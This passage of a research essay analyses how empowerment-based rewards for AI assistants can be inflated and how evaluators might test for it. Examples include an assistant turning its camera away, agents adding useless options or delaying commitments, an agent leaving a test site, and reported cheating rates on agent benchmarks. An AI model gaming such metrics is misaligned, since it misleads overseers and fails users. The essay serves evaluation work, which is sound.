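*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids simulation and estimates effective empowerment from recorded interaction. The method is contrastive, meaning that a neural network learns to pick out what really happened from a set of alternatives. During training it receives one moment and a batch of later states, only one of which actually followed, and learns to give that one the highest score. One set of scores uses the person's action and another leaves it out. If training succeeds, the scores for a later state $g$ approach two log ratios:

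$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)^{\top}\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^H,a^R)}{C_1\,P(g)} \qquad\quad \phi'(s,a^R)^{\top}\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(g)}$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and $\phi$, $\phi'$ and $\psi$ are lists of numbers that the network computes. $P(g)$ is how common $g$ is among all recorded futures. The assistant's reward is the score with the action minus the score without it. $P(g)$ cancels, which leaves

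$$r = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^H,a^R)}{P(g\mid s,a^R)} + \log\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

The first term measures how much more likely the person's action made the state that followed, and its average is the mutual information. In the corridor with four doors, suppose the person uses each door equally often and has just taken door C, and the room behind it makes up one eighth of all recorded futures. The score is log2(1 ÷ ⅛) = 3 bits with the action and log2(¼ ÷ ⅛) = 1 bit without it, so the reward is the difference, 2 bits (calculated by hand, leaving out the constants).

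Random noise raises variance but not this estimate. If the wind decides where the person ends up, knowing the action doesn't improve the prediction, so the two scores are equal. The leftover term can still raise the estimate. Myers and colleagues treat the offsets $C_1$ and $C_2$ as constants, which shift every reward equally and so can't change what the assistant does. Their training also matches later states back to earlier moments, which should keep the offsets constant if training succeeds completely. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a related estimator that matches in one direction only. It warns that the offsets can depend on the situation and the action, and that some bias can remain after ordinary training. An assistant could then get more reward by steering toward situations with a favourable offset. For example, a state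 with 0.5 bits of true influence and an offset of 0.8 would score higher than one with 1 bit and no offset.

### An assistant that looks away

Myers and colleagues warn, without giving an example, that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations might exploit the shared state their method assumes, a form of reward hacking. Hiding the *present* state from the measure can raise the true figure, even though the data-processing inequality means that hiding *later* states can only lower it.

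Suppose a lift chooses at random between two floors and shows its choice on a panel. The passenger presses the matching button out of habit, but the buttons aren't connected to anything. An assistant that can see the panel can predict both the button and the floor, so the button adds no information about the floor, and the assistant estimates the passenger's empowerment at 0 bits. If the assistant turns its camera away from the panel, it sees only that the passenger always arrives at the floor whose button they pressed. The estimate rises to 1 bit, although the passenger still has no control over the lift.

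This is ordinary confounding, where a hidden cause produces both the action and the outcome. More data or a better network would not help, because the correlation would still be there. A tester can expose the problem by having someone press buttons at random, which removes the match between button and floor. A designer can prevent it by computing the reward from sensors that the assistant can't move, switch off or filter. But those sensors would have to record everything that influences the person's choices, which in a home or an office soon becomes surveillance.

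Nobody has reported an assistant doing this. The simulations by Myers and colleagues gave the assistant the full state, so it had no opportunity.

### Unpredictability in place of influence

The coding assistant by Ellis and colleagues relies on a simpler estimate. The mutual information between the programmer's next piece of text, $A$, and the later program, $S^+$, is a difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits:

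$$I(A;S^+) = H(A) - H(A\mid S^+) \le H(A)$$

$H(A)$ is how uncertain the next piece of text is beforehand, and $H(A\mid S^+)$ is how uncertain it remains for someone who sees the later program. Ellis and colleagues drop $H(A\mid S^+)$, which leaves an upper bound. This bound measures how unpredictable the programmer's typing is, whether or not it has any effect.

Suppose a programmer types 0 or 1 at random as a placeholder and later overwrites it. The keypress has 1 bit of entropy. The finished program contains no trace of it, so a reader is still 1 bit uncertain about which key was pressed. The keypress's influence is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits, but the bound is still 1 bit. The size of this gap depends on the horizon. Ellis and colleagues use the shortest horizon, and text in their formal model can only be added, so a keypress is always still there a moment later and the bound is close to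 the actual influence. The gap can be large over the hours it takes to write and revise a program.

The Empower method estimates the entropy from a single sample, as minus the logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to the text that came next. To build the training data, it cuts a finished program at a random point and keeps the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The threshold was about 80% in the simulations and 1 in 16 in the study with real programmers (both converted by hand from the settings in the paper), so the assistant in that study learned to complete much less predictable text.

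The language model that judges the text has no access to the problem the program is meant to solve, so it can count choices that the problem already determines. It can also count library functions the programmer has never heard of. Ellis and colleagues describe their estimate as a rough approximation that works well in practice, and their participants' preferences support that.

Their assistant also can't inflate the estimate by making people erratic. It learns from existing programs (4,138 attempted solutions written by a language model), so nothing it does during training changes how predictable those programs are. If a designer used the same bound as a live reward, however, an assistant could score well by moving buttons around at random, because this would make people's next click harder to predict.

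Keeping the term that Ellis and colleagues drop requires estimating how well the outcome reveals the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes doing this by training a model to guess the action from the states before and after it. For the overwritten placeholder, the guesses would be no better than chance, so the estimate would be zero. If the entropy of the action is known, the model's errors lower the estimate on average, which makes it a lower bound. But a lower bound can also rise without any gain in control. If a person has 2 bits of influence, the estimate might be only 1.2 bits because the model is poor. An assistant could then bring the estimate closer to 2 by making actions easier to trace, as could a designer by training the model for longer.

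### People who move at random

An estimate can assume the person has too much competence, as in the menu example with an overrated β, or none at all. Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment by how the user, the bystander and the assistant actually behave, but their estimator simplifies all three. For each action a person could take, it simulates the person taking that action once while everyone else acts at random. In the remaining two steps, everyone acts at random, including the person and the assistant. The estimator then compares where the person ends up after each first action.

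This may explain one of the stranger results from Yang and colleagues. In one set of gridworlds, the assistant could move any box and could also freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. When the assistant inferred the user's goal, the bystander lost empowerment in 96% of layouts with freezing and 58% without. When it maximised the user's empowerment, the figures were 27% and 31%, a difference well within chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to remove interference, while the empowerment estimate already modelled the bystander as moving at random, which gave the assistant less reason to intervene.

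They didn't run the assistant with a more realistic model of the bystander to test this, and the two assistants differ in other ways. The estimator also models the assistant as acting randomly, which may also have contributed. In the simulated steps, the assistant freezes people or leaves them alone at random, so a real plan to keep the bystander frozen would add little to the user's estimate.

The false assumption that seems to have protected somebody here can also inflate the user's figure. Suppose a person can walk freely between two rooms and the measure looks three steps ahead. In the simulation, the first step is deliberate and the next two are random, so the first step has no effect on where the person ends up, and the estimate is 0 bits. If the assistant fits a lock that traps the person in whichever room they enter first, they can no longer change their mind, but the first step now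 determines where they end up, and the estimate rises to 1 bit. A person who can plan all three steps can choose which room to end up in with or without the lock, so their capacity is 1 bit in both cases (calculated by hand).

Simulated and actual behaviour often differ in this field. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) says that standard empowerment-based controllers evaluate states with one distribution of actions and choose actions with another, and it proposes a method that uses the same distribution for both. Errors in a learned model of the world have a similar effect. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes that they may lead an empowerment-seeking agent toward states where its intervention increases uncertainty.

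### Inflated figures in experiments with language models

Song and colleagues report the clearest observed cases of misleadingly high estimates. They measured the effective empowerment of language-model agents, not of people with assistants, to see whether it could stand in for tests of ability. Their estimator, EELMA, converts text into lists of numbers and then subtracts one contrastive score from another, much as Myers and colleagues' estimator does. In two small games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

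The empowerment estimates were less dependable on realistic tasks. In a test on a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly, but its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of two stronger models. It had left the test site for the real internet in 43 of 106 attempts, and the variety of pages it reached there raised its estimate. In a customer-service test where the agents succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the smallest models had the highest estimates. They invented many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and the estimator counted this variety as influence.

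The estimate was in a sense correct, since the commands did determine the error messages. Those messages are useless outcomes, like the closets, and a more accurate estimator would count them too. Song and colleagues recommend using empowerment only alongside measures of task success, and warn that optimising for it can lead agents to game the metric.

Other results do show estimation errors. Mutual information can't be negative, but EELMA gave an average of −0.094 bits when an agent typed invalid login details. It gave 0.268 bits for valid details, so the error for invalid details was at least a third as large as the estimate for valid ones. Three training runs of the estimator for GPT-4o-mini on the Reddit tasks gave 0.47, 0.43 and 0.37 bits, so a reported rise of 0.1 bits on such a task could come from retraining alone.

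### One set of data, five estimates

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer estimator that learns only from recordings. It aims to estimate the maximum influence an agent could have, rather than the influence of whoever made the recordings. To do this, it trains an imaginary agent with 50 skills, or ways of behaving, to make the futures those skills lead to as easy to tell apart as possible. In a maze with teleporters that lead to random exits, the estimate correctly falls sharply at each entrance, because the agent can't control where it comes out.

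Garg and colleagues compared it with four existing methods on the same recordings of two tasks. One method gave its maximum value almost everywhere, one gave virtually unbounded values, one was noisy but roughly sensible, and one failed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they had to adapt all four methods, which normally learn by interacting with the world, and three of the methods measure the influence of single actions instead of skills. They also judged the results by eye, since nobody can compute the true values for these tasks. Still, a designer could have chosen any of the four in good faith.

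Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. One setting in the new estimator controls how closely the imaginary agent must imitate the recordings. In a task where a four-legged robot plays with a ball, one value of this setting produced estimates that were highest around the ball. With a value ten times as large, the estimate was lower right at the ball than in the surrounding area, because most recordings near the ball showed the robot dribbling and the imaginary agent learned to do little else.

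Some settings also cap the estimate. A common contrastive estimate that compares the real action with N alternatives can't exceed log2(N + 1) bits. Garg and colleagues used seven alternatives in one of the methods they tested, so its ceiling was 3 bits. For a person with 6 bits of influence, using 63 alternatives instead would raise the ceiling to 6 bits and could double the reported figure, even if that influence stayed the same (calculated by hand).

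Precision can also inflate an estimate. Garg and colleagues point out that in a world without randomness, their measure reaches its maximum as soon as no two skills pass through the same state, however close their paths are. Fifty skills whose paths are a millimetre apart would score about 5.6 bits (calculated by hand). Garg and colleagues add a little noise to the agent's actions so that paths must be clearly separate to count in full.

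### Checking a rise with a second method and with noise

An evaluator can check a reported rise by estimating it again with a method that fails in a different way. If the first estimate was based on variance, a good second method is a model that guesses the action from the outcome, because uncontrolled noise makes guessing harder. Small test cases with known answers show what each method is sensitive to. In the table, the person takes each of two actions equally often (all figures calculated by hand).

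| Test case | Capacity | Variance of end points | Entropy of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actions lead to −1 and +1 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |
| The actions lead to −10 and +10 | 1 bit | 100 | 1 bit |
| Noise with standard deviation 2 decides the end point | 0 bits | 4 | 1 bit |
| Something overwrites the action, and the end point is always 0 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 bit |

The evaluator can also test the estimator by adding noise. They run the same task twice, the second time adding to the recorded state something random that the person can't affect, such as a flickering light. True empowerment stays the same, so any consistent rise is an estimator error. With data already recorded, the evaluator can instead shuffle the actions among trials that began in the same state. This breaks any link between action and outcome, so a sound estimate should be close to zero.

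Even an estimate calculated directly from observed frequencies can overstate a person's control when the sample is small. If there are four actions and 64 equally likely outcomes, and the actions have no effect on the outcomes, 100 trials give an estimate of about 1.2 bits on average, because chance matches are counted as influence. The estimate falls to about 0.01 bits with 10,000 trials, or to about 0.07 bits with 100 trials and only four outcomes (all calculated by hand). An assistant could therefore raise an estimate based on few trials by making outcomes more varied at random.

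Counting frequencies is also a poor second method when states are described in text. When Song and colleagues had a language model rephrase the descriptions of game states, counting treated each wording as a separate state, and its estimates were off by 0.30 bits in one game and 0.44 in the other. Their own estimator was off by 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that a rise is real. Both would report 1 bit for the passenger in the lift if they learned from records that omit the panel, so checking that case requires a tester who chooses the actions at random. The evaluator also has to keep the second estimator out of training. Once an assistant earns reward from both, it can look for states that both overrate, and the evaluator then needs a third estimator.

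## How to test an assistant and choose a correction

A second estimator can show that the first was wrong, but neither shows whether people got what they wanted. For that, an evaluator has to compare the reported rise with outcomes measured independently of it. The following tests do this, in order:

1. Record people's goals before they start, then measure their success, time and effort with and without the assistant.
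2. Remove the options the assistant added and see whether anyone loses.
3. Send the assistant scripted requests for commitments.
4. Recompute the rise with other human models and other estimators.
5. Push the assistant harder toward empowerment and look for the point where measured empowerment and success part.

The goals come first because the later tests reuse them, and because people may change what they say they wanted after seeing a list of options.

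### Success against recorded goals

Before seeing the assistant, each participant writes down what would count as success. For a trip, this might be the destination, the latest arrival time, the budget and anything to avoid. The evaluator hides the note from the assistant and randomly assigns the participant to the new assistant, the previous version or no assistant. Someone who doesn't know the assignment then checks the result against the note. The test needs the previous version because a reported rise in empowerment is usually a comparison between two assistants.

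People change their minds while planning, so participants should be free to revise the note, and the evaluator should keep both versions. If a goal changed on the assistant's advice, the change may reflect learning or persuasion. Scoring the result against each version shows how much the score depends on which it was. Some participants should also face a change of circumstances halfway through, such as a cancelled train, because an option that looked useless may then matter.

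These comparisons need more people than most studies of assistants have had. An evaluator needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 70% to 80% (calculated by hand).

The coding study by Ellis and colleagues is a good example of measuring outcomes independently, since none of its results for participants relied on the empowerment estimate. Eighteen programmers each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Most of the programmers (78%) preferred the empowerment-trained assistant. The group also accepted more of its suggestions and deleted less of the accepted text, removing 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion compared with 12.91 for the other assistant.

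The preference is uncertain because the sample is so small. Fourteen of 18 gives a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 94%, and a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.031 (both calculated by hand). The reported p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test. The programmers also rated the empowerment assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be chance.

The study's main gap is that it doesn't report how many participants solved their problem. It also can't show how much either assistant helped compared with no assistant, because everyone worked alone first and so had a head start when they began using one.

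Acceptance is a poor substitute for success. In the simulations, the ten-token assistant came close to the empowerment assistant on acceptance with two of the three models, but not on correct programs. Ellis and colleagues suspect that short suggestions are simply easier to accept. They therefore also scored each assistant by a discounted pass rate:

$$\text{DPR} = \mathbf{1}[\text{program correct}] \times 0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \,+\, 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

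An incorrect program scores zero. A correct one scores 0.82 if the programmer read 1,000 suggested tokens and wrote 200, and 0.55 if they read 5,000 (calculated by hand). Evaluators of other assistants could use minutes or clicks instead of tokens, but they would still have to choose how heavily to weigh reading against writing, as the researchers did here.

### Whether approval is a safe check

Asking users whether they liked the assistant takes much less effort than checking their goals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how far to trust users' answers. They say an assistant disempowers people if it leads them toward false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. This is different from defining disempowerment as a fall in channel capacity.

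The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

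They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had above-average approval. When there were signs that the harm had happened, approval was well below average if people had judged or acted against their own values, but above average if they had adopted false beliefs. For example, some people immediately regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, whereas most of those who had come to believe a conspiracy theory kept believing it.

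The low ratings are partly a result of the study's method, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs of actions against a person's values. The ratings also came from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply. The study still shows that people can approve of a reply when they haven't noticed its harm, but it doesn't prove that they prefer to be misled. An evaluator can use approval to catch an assistant that wastes people's time, but not one that talks them out of what they came to do.

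A model trained to predict approval may also fail to catch disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies had little effect on how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

Evaluators can partly make up for this by contacting participants weeks later, showing them their original note and asking whether they would make the same choice again. This takes time, and some participants won't reply. It will also miss some regret, since people may come to like a choice they can't reverse, as the students with the art posters did.

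### Removing options, requesting commitments and recomputing

For the removal test, the evaluator gives a random half of the participants a version without the added options. The evaluator should compare the two groups' average success and also check whether any recorded goal could be satisfied only by an added option, because an average can hide large losses for a few people. Even if nobody in a sample of 300 is worse off without the options, up to about 1% of users could still be (calculated by hand), so the evaluator has to deliberately recruit people with uncommon needs.

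The evaluator should remove the options all at once and then restore them in groups. Removing them one at a time can be misleading if two of them serve the same need. If a platform has two step-free routes, removing either one harms nobody, but removing both leaves a wheelchair user unable to reach the platform.

For the commitment test, testers send matched pairs of requests, such as one to buy a home for life and one to sell an inherited house. They record how often the assistant asks for confirmation, how long it takes to act and whether it suggests reconsidering. Some requests should contain a mistake, such as a booking for the wrong month, because otherwise an assistant that never questions a request would pass.

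When recomputing the rise, the evaluator should report a range instead of a single figure. The range should cover results from every human model that fits participants' behavior and from at least two estimators with different weaknesses. If the rise becomes a fall under a plausible human model, the reported figure depends more on that model than on the assistant.

The test scripts should stay secret from the developers and the assistant, because some current models readily exploit tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan did not test empowerment objectives, so these rates can't be used to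 predict how often an assistant would inflate measured empowerment. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and an evaluator of empowerment should do the same.

### Raising the optimization pressure

An assistant may pass the other tests only because its training has not yet optimized strongly for empowerment. To check, a developer can train several versions with increasing weights on empowerment. Best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant drafts N replies and sends the one with the highest estimated empowerment, takes less compute. With either method, the evaluator measures success against recorded goals at each weight or value of N.

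Theory gives reason to expect measured empowerment and success to diverge at some point. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. The paper proves that, if an agent can mix its behaviours freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is the same for every behaviour. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often each situation occurs. Unless the proxy and the true reward weight situations in the same proportions, some shift between situations will raise one and lower the other.

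The theorem covers rewards attached to states and actions. It therefore applies to capacity if the designer calculates capacity once for each state, but not directly to effective empowerment, which changes with the assistant's own behaviour. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce the harmful shift. If the agent has only a finite list of behaviours to choose from, imperfect proxies can be safe.

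Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why optimizing a proxy may help a person at first and harm them later. In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for shared resources, but the proxy used to reward the assistant includes only some of them. Suppose an assistant has ten units of effort to divide between finding options, x, and checking that bookings are correct, y, and the person's benefit is √x + √y. At first x is 1, y is 5 and four units are idle, for a benefit of 3.2. An assistant rewarded only for options puts the idle effort into x, which raises the benefit to 4.5. It then moves effort from checking to options, and when x is 10 and y is 0, the benefit is back to 3.2 (calculated by hand). A test that ended when x reached 5 would have shown only improvement. The paper shows that updating the proxy over time can lead to better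 results.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. For example, average traffic speed correlates with short commuting times when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. For an assistant, the previous version is a natural base policy, so the test is whether people do worse with the new version than with the old one.

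A short derivation shows how far a correlation can be trusted. Measure empowerment and success in standard deviations from their averages under the previous version, and let r be the correlation between them. Measured empowerment then has one part that follows success and another, with weight √(1 − r²), that is unrelated to it. Training can raise the unrelated part by at most √D, where D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new version has changed the mix of situations people end up in. If measured empowerment rises by Δ_E, the change in success Δ_S therefore satisfies

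$$\Delta_S \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta_E - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}$$

Suppose r is 0.6 and the new version puts people in a certain kind of situation 40% of the time instead of 10%, with nothing else changed. Then D is 1. If measured empowerment rises by 0.9 standard deviations, success must rise by at least 0.17. If it rises by only 0.7, success could fall by 0.17 (calculated by hand).

For best-of-N sampling, D is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). The table shows how strong the correlation must be to guarantee that success doesn't fall, assuming estimated empowerment follows a bell curve. The figures were calculated by hand.

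| Replies to choose from | Average rise in measured empowerment | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.6 is therefore enough to rule out harm with four replies but not with eight. This is the worst case; if empowerment and success follow a two-dimensional bell curve, success keeps rising at r times the rate of measured empowerment, however many replies there are. Because the same correlation is compatible with both steady improvement and eventual harm, the evaluator has to increase the number of replies and check whether success falls.

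### An invented travel assistant put through the tests

Suppose a company retrains its travel-planning assistant with a bonus for empowerment. The earlier version offered eight itineraries for each trip and the new one offers 64, so the company reports that empowerment rose from 3 bits to 6. An evaluator recruits 600 people and assigns 200 each to the earlier version, the new version and no assistant. The test results below are invented. The figures for empowerment and goal-attainment power were calculated by hand, except the second estimator's.

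| Test | What the evaluator measures | Earlier version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | Empowerment, counting every itinerary | 3.0 bits | 6.0 bits |
| Recorded goals | Trips that met every requirement (62% with no assistant) | 78% | 74% |
| Recorded goals | Average planning time (41 minutes with no assistant) | 19 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Recorded goals | Itineraries the person opened | 5 | 14 |
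| Removal | People whose goal only an added itinerary could meet | – | 6 of 200 |
| Removal | Empowerment, counting near-copies once | 3.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Commitments | Average confirmations before buying a non-refundable ticket | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Commitments | Average confirmations before exchanging a ticket for open credit | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Recomputing | Goal-attainment power if β = 5, as the company assumed | 2.87 bits | 4.98 bits |
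| Recomputing | Goal-attainment power if β = 3, as participants' choices suggest | 2.14 bits | 1.90 bits |
| Recomputing | Second estimator, which guesses the choice from the trip taken | 2.9 bits | 3.9 bits |

The new version shows no sign of helping people more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success (calculated by hand) runs from a 12-point fall to a 4-point rise, and planning took eight minutes longer.

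However, eight of the added itineraries were useful. Two were the only ones that worked for six travellers who needed step-free stations, and the other six itineraries helped when the evaluator cancelled a train. The remaining 48 were near-copies, such as the same journey with a different seat. So the number of useful itineraries rose from 8 to 16, a real gain of 1 bit, and the other 2 bits were inflation. The second estimator also found a rise of about 1 bit, because it could not distinguish between choices of near-copies that lead to the same trip.

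Goal-attainment power rises by 2.11 bits with the company's human model but falls by 0.24 bits with the model fitted to participants. Travellers' success fell only slightly because the near-copies gave most of them several suitable itineraries to find, while the formula assumes that only one is suitable.

There was a separate problem in the commitment test. The assistant questioned the ticket purchase about three times as often as the exchange, even though both cost the same and were equally hard to undo. The earlier version of the assistant treated the two requests almost alike, so the empowerment bonus probably caused the difference.

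Finally, the company trains versions with other weights, and the evaluator tests them on simulated travellers fitted to the participants' behaviour.

| Weight on empowerment (new version = 1) | Measured empowerment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (earlier version) | 3.0 bits | 78% |
| ¼ | 4.0 bits | 82% |
| ½ | 5.0 bits | 80% |
| 1 | 6.0 bits | 74% |
| 2 | 7.0 bits | 61% |

Measured empowerment keeps rising as the weight increases, but success peaks at about a quarter of the weight the company used. The travellers are simulated, so the evaluator should confirm the peak with real people. That would be expensive, because detecting a rise from 78% to 82% takes about 1,600 people per group (calculated by hand). A company could reasonably run a smaller test that only rules out a large loss.

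### What each correction costs

Reducing the weight on empowerment is the simplest correction, and an experiment supports it. The spacecraft copilot by Du and colleagues worked best with a weight of 0.001 and hovered when the weight was too high. Other designers can't copy that number, because it depends on the units. Measuring the craft's position in units a hundred times smaller would make its variance 10,000 times larger, so the equivalent weight would be 0.0000001 (calculated by hand).

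A small weight on the empowerment bonus also helps only if the assistant has another reward. The copilot already had a reward for landing, so the bonus only had to make landing easier. An assistant with no other information about what people want would behave the same with a smaller weight, since multiplying its only reward by a constant doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. One weight may not suit everyone. With the bonus, a simulated pilot who used only the side thrusters landed 10.8% of the time instead of 2.8%, while a pilot who kept repeating the previous action did no better.

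Heitzig and Potham instead limit how hard the assistant pursues the score. Their assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\,\beta_r Q}$$

where Q is the action's long-term score in bits and β_r sets how strongly the assistant favours high scores. Besides guarding against errors in the model, this soft maximization allows for aspects of human power that the measure will almost certainly miss. Suppose one of ten actions scores 1 bit more than the others. The assistant chooses it 18% of the time if β_r is 1, 78% if it is 5 and 99% if it is 10 (calculated by hand). A low β_r limits the damage when the high score is a mistake, but when the score is right, the assistant usually does something worse.

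Soft maximization can also fail when there are many ways to inflate the score. Suppose one useful action scores 4 bits and 100 slightly different ways of adding useless options each score 3.5. With β_r at 5, the assistant adds useless options about 95% of the time (calculated by hand). It would never do so if it always took the highest-scoring action. To prevent this, the designer would have to group similar actions before applying soft maximization.

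Heitzig and Potham also mention letting the assistant pursue some other objective on condition that people's long-term power doesn't fall. This removes the incentive to add useless options, since the assistant isn't rewarded for extra empowerment. But they warn that the condition may be impossible to satisfy, and it could require the assistant to obstruct people who want to give up options.

Combining empowerment with goal inference addresses a weakness of each. In the gridworld, goal inference was fast when the true goal was on the assistant's list, but it sometimes trapped the person when the goal was missing. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would free the person, because the assistant would then move the block off the goal. They left hybrids to future work, but their results allow a rough estimate.

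Suppose the assistant starts with a list of two goals and switches to empowerment if the person hasn't succeeded within 20 steps. Suppose also that the person always succeeds after the switch, taking another 4.8 steps on average. For a person starting at the centre, this hybrid takes 2.57 steps when the list includes the goal and about 13 when it doesn't. Pure empowerment takes 4.8 steps, so the hybrid is faster on average if the list includes the goal more than about 79% of the time. If the assistant switches after ten steps instead, 62% is enough (calculated by hand). The designer has to set this delay, and outside a gridworld it may be hard to tell someone who is stuck from someone who is thinking. A hybrid can also adjust gradually by updating a prior over goals, but then the assistant has to collect evidence about what each person wants.

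The most direct correction for delayed commitments would be to exempt explicit instructions from the empowerment objective. The assistant would still use empowerment to decide what to offer unprompted, but it would carry out a clear request after a fixed number of confirmations, regardless of the effect on the score. None of the experiments described here tested this rule. The closest support is Heitzig and Potham's result that their assistant eventually obeys a confirmed order, which holds for one simple model.

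Deciding what counts as an instruction is difficult. Each thruster press was a command to the spacecraft copilot, which helped by overriding some of them. An exemption would have to cover "land now" but not every key press, so the designer must choose how high-level a command has to be for the assistant to always obey it. An assistant could also influence what people ask for. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study repeatedly asked Claude to tell them what to do, and a rule about following instructions gives little protection to someone who instructs the assistant to decide for them.

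The training method used by Ellis and colleagues avoids many of these problems because an assistant that learns from finished programs can't raise the score. It isn't rewarded for adding options, delaying the programmer or making outcomes more varied. If the estimate of predictability is poor, the assistant stops too early or too late, but it can't learn to exploit the error. Some inflation could become possible if developers later retrained the assistant on programs written with its help, because its own habits would make the text look more predictable.

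The drawback is that the assistant learns only to do what people would probably have done anyway. It won't discover a better way to help, and it will give a programmer with an unusual plan the usual continuation. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that take predictable actions on a person's behalf, but a predictable action can still be important. For example, someone who books the same train home every Friday may not want an assistant to pay for it without asking.

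For the travel assistant, the company could cut the weight to a quarter and exempt explicit bookings. It should make sure that the two step-free itineraries remain available, because losing them would barely change an average over all travellers. The evaluator would then have to repeat the commitment test with undecided travellers, since an assistant that can no longer gain by delaying a purchase might gain by persuading them not to request one.
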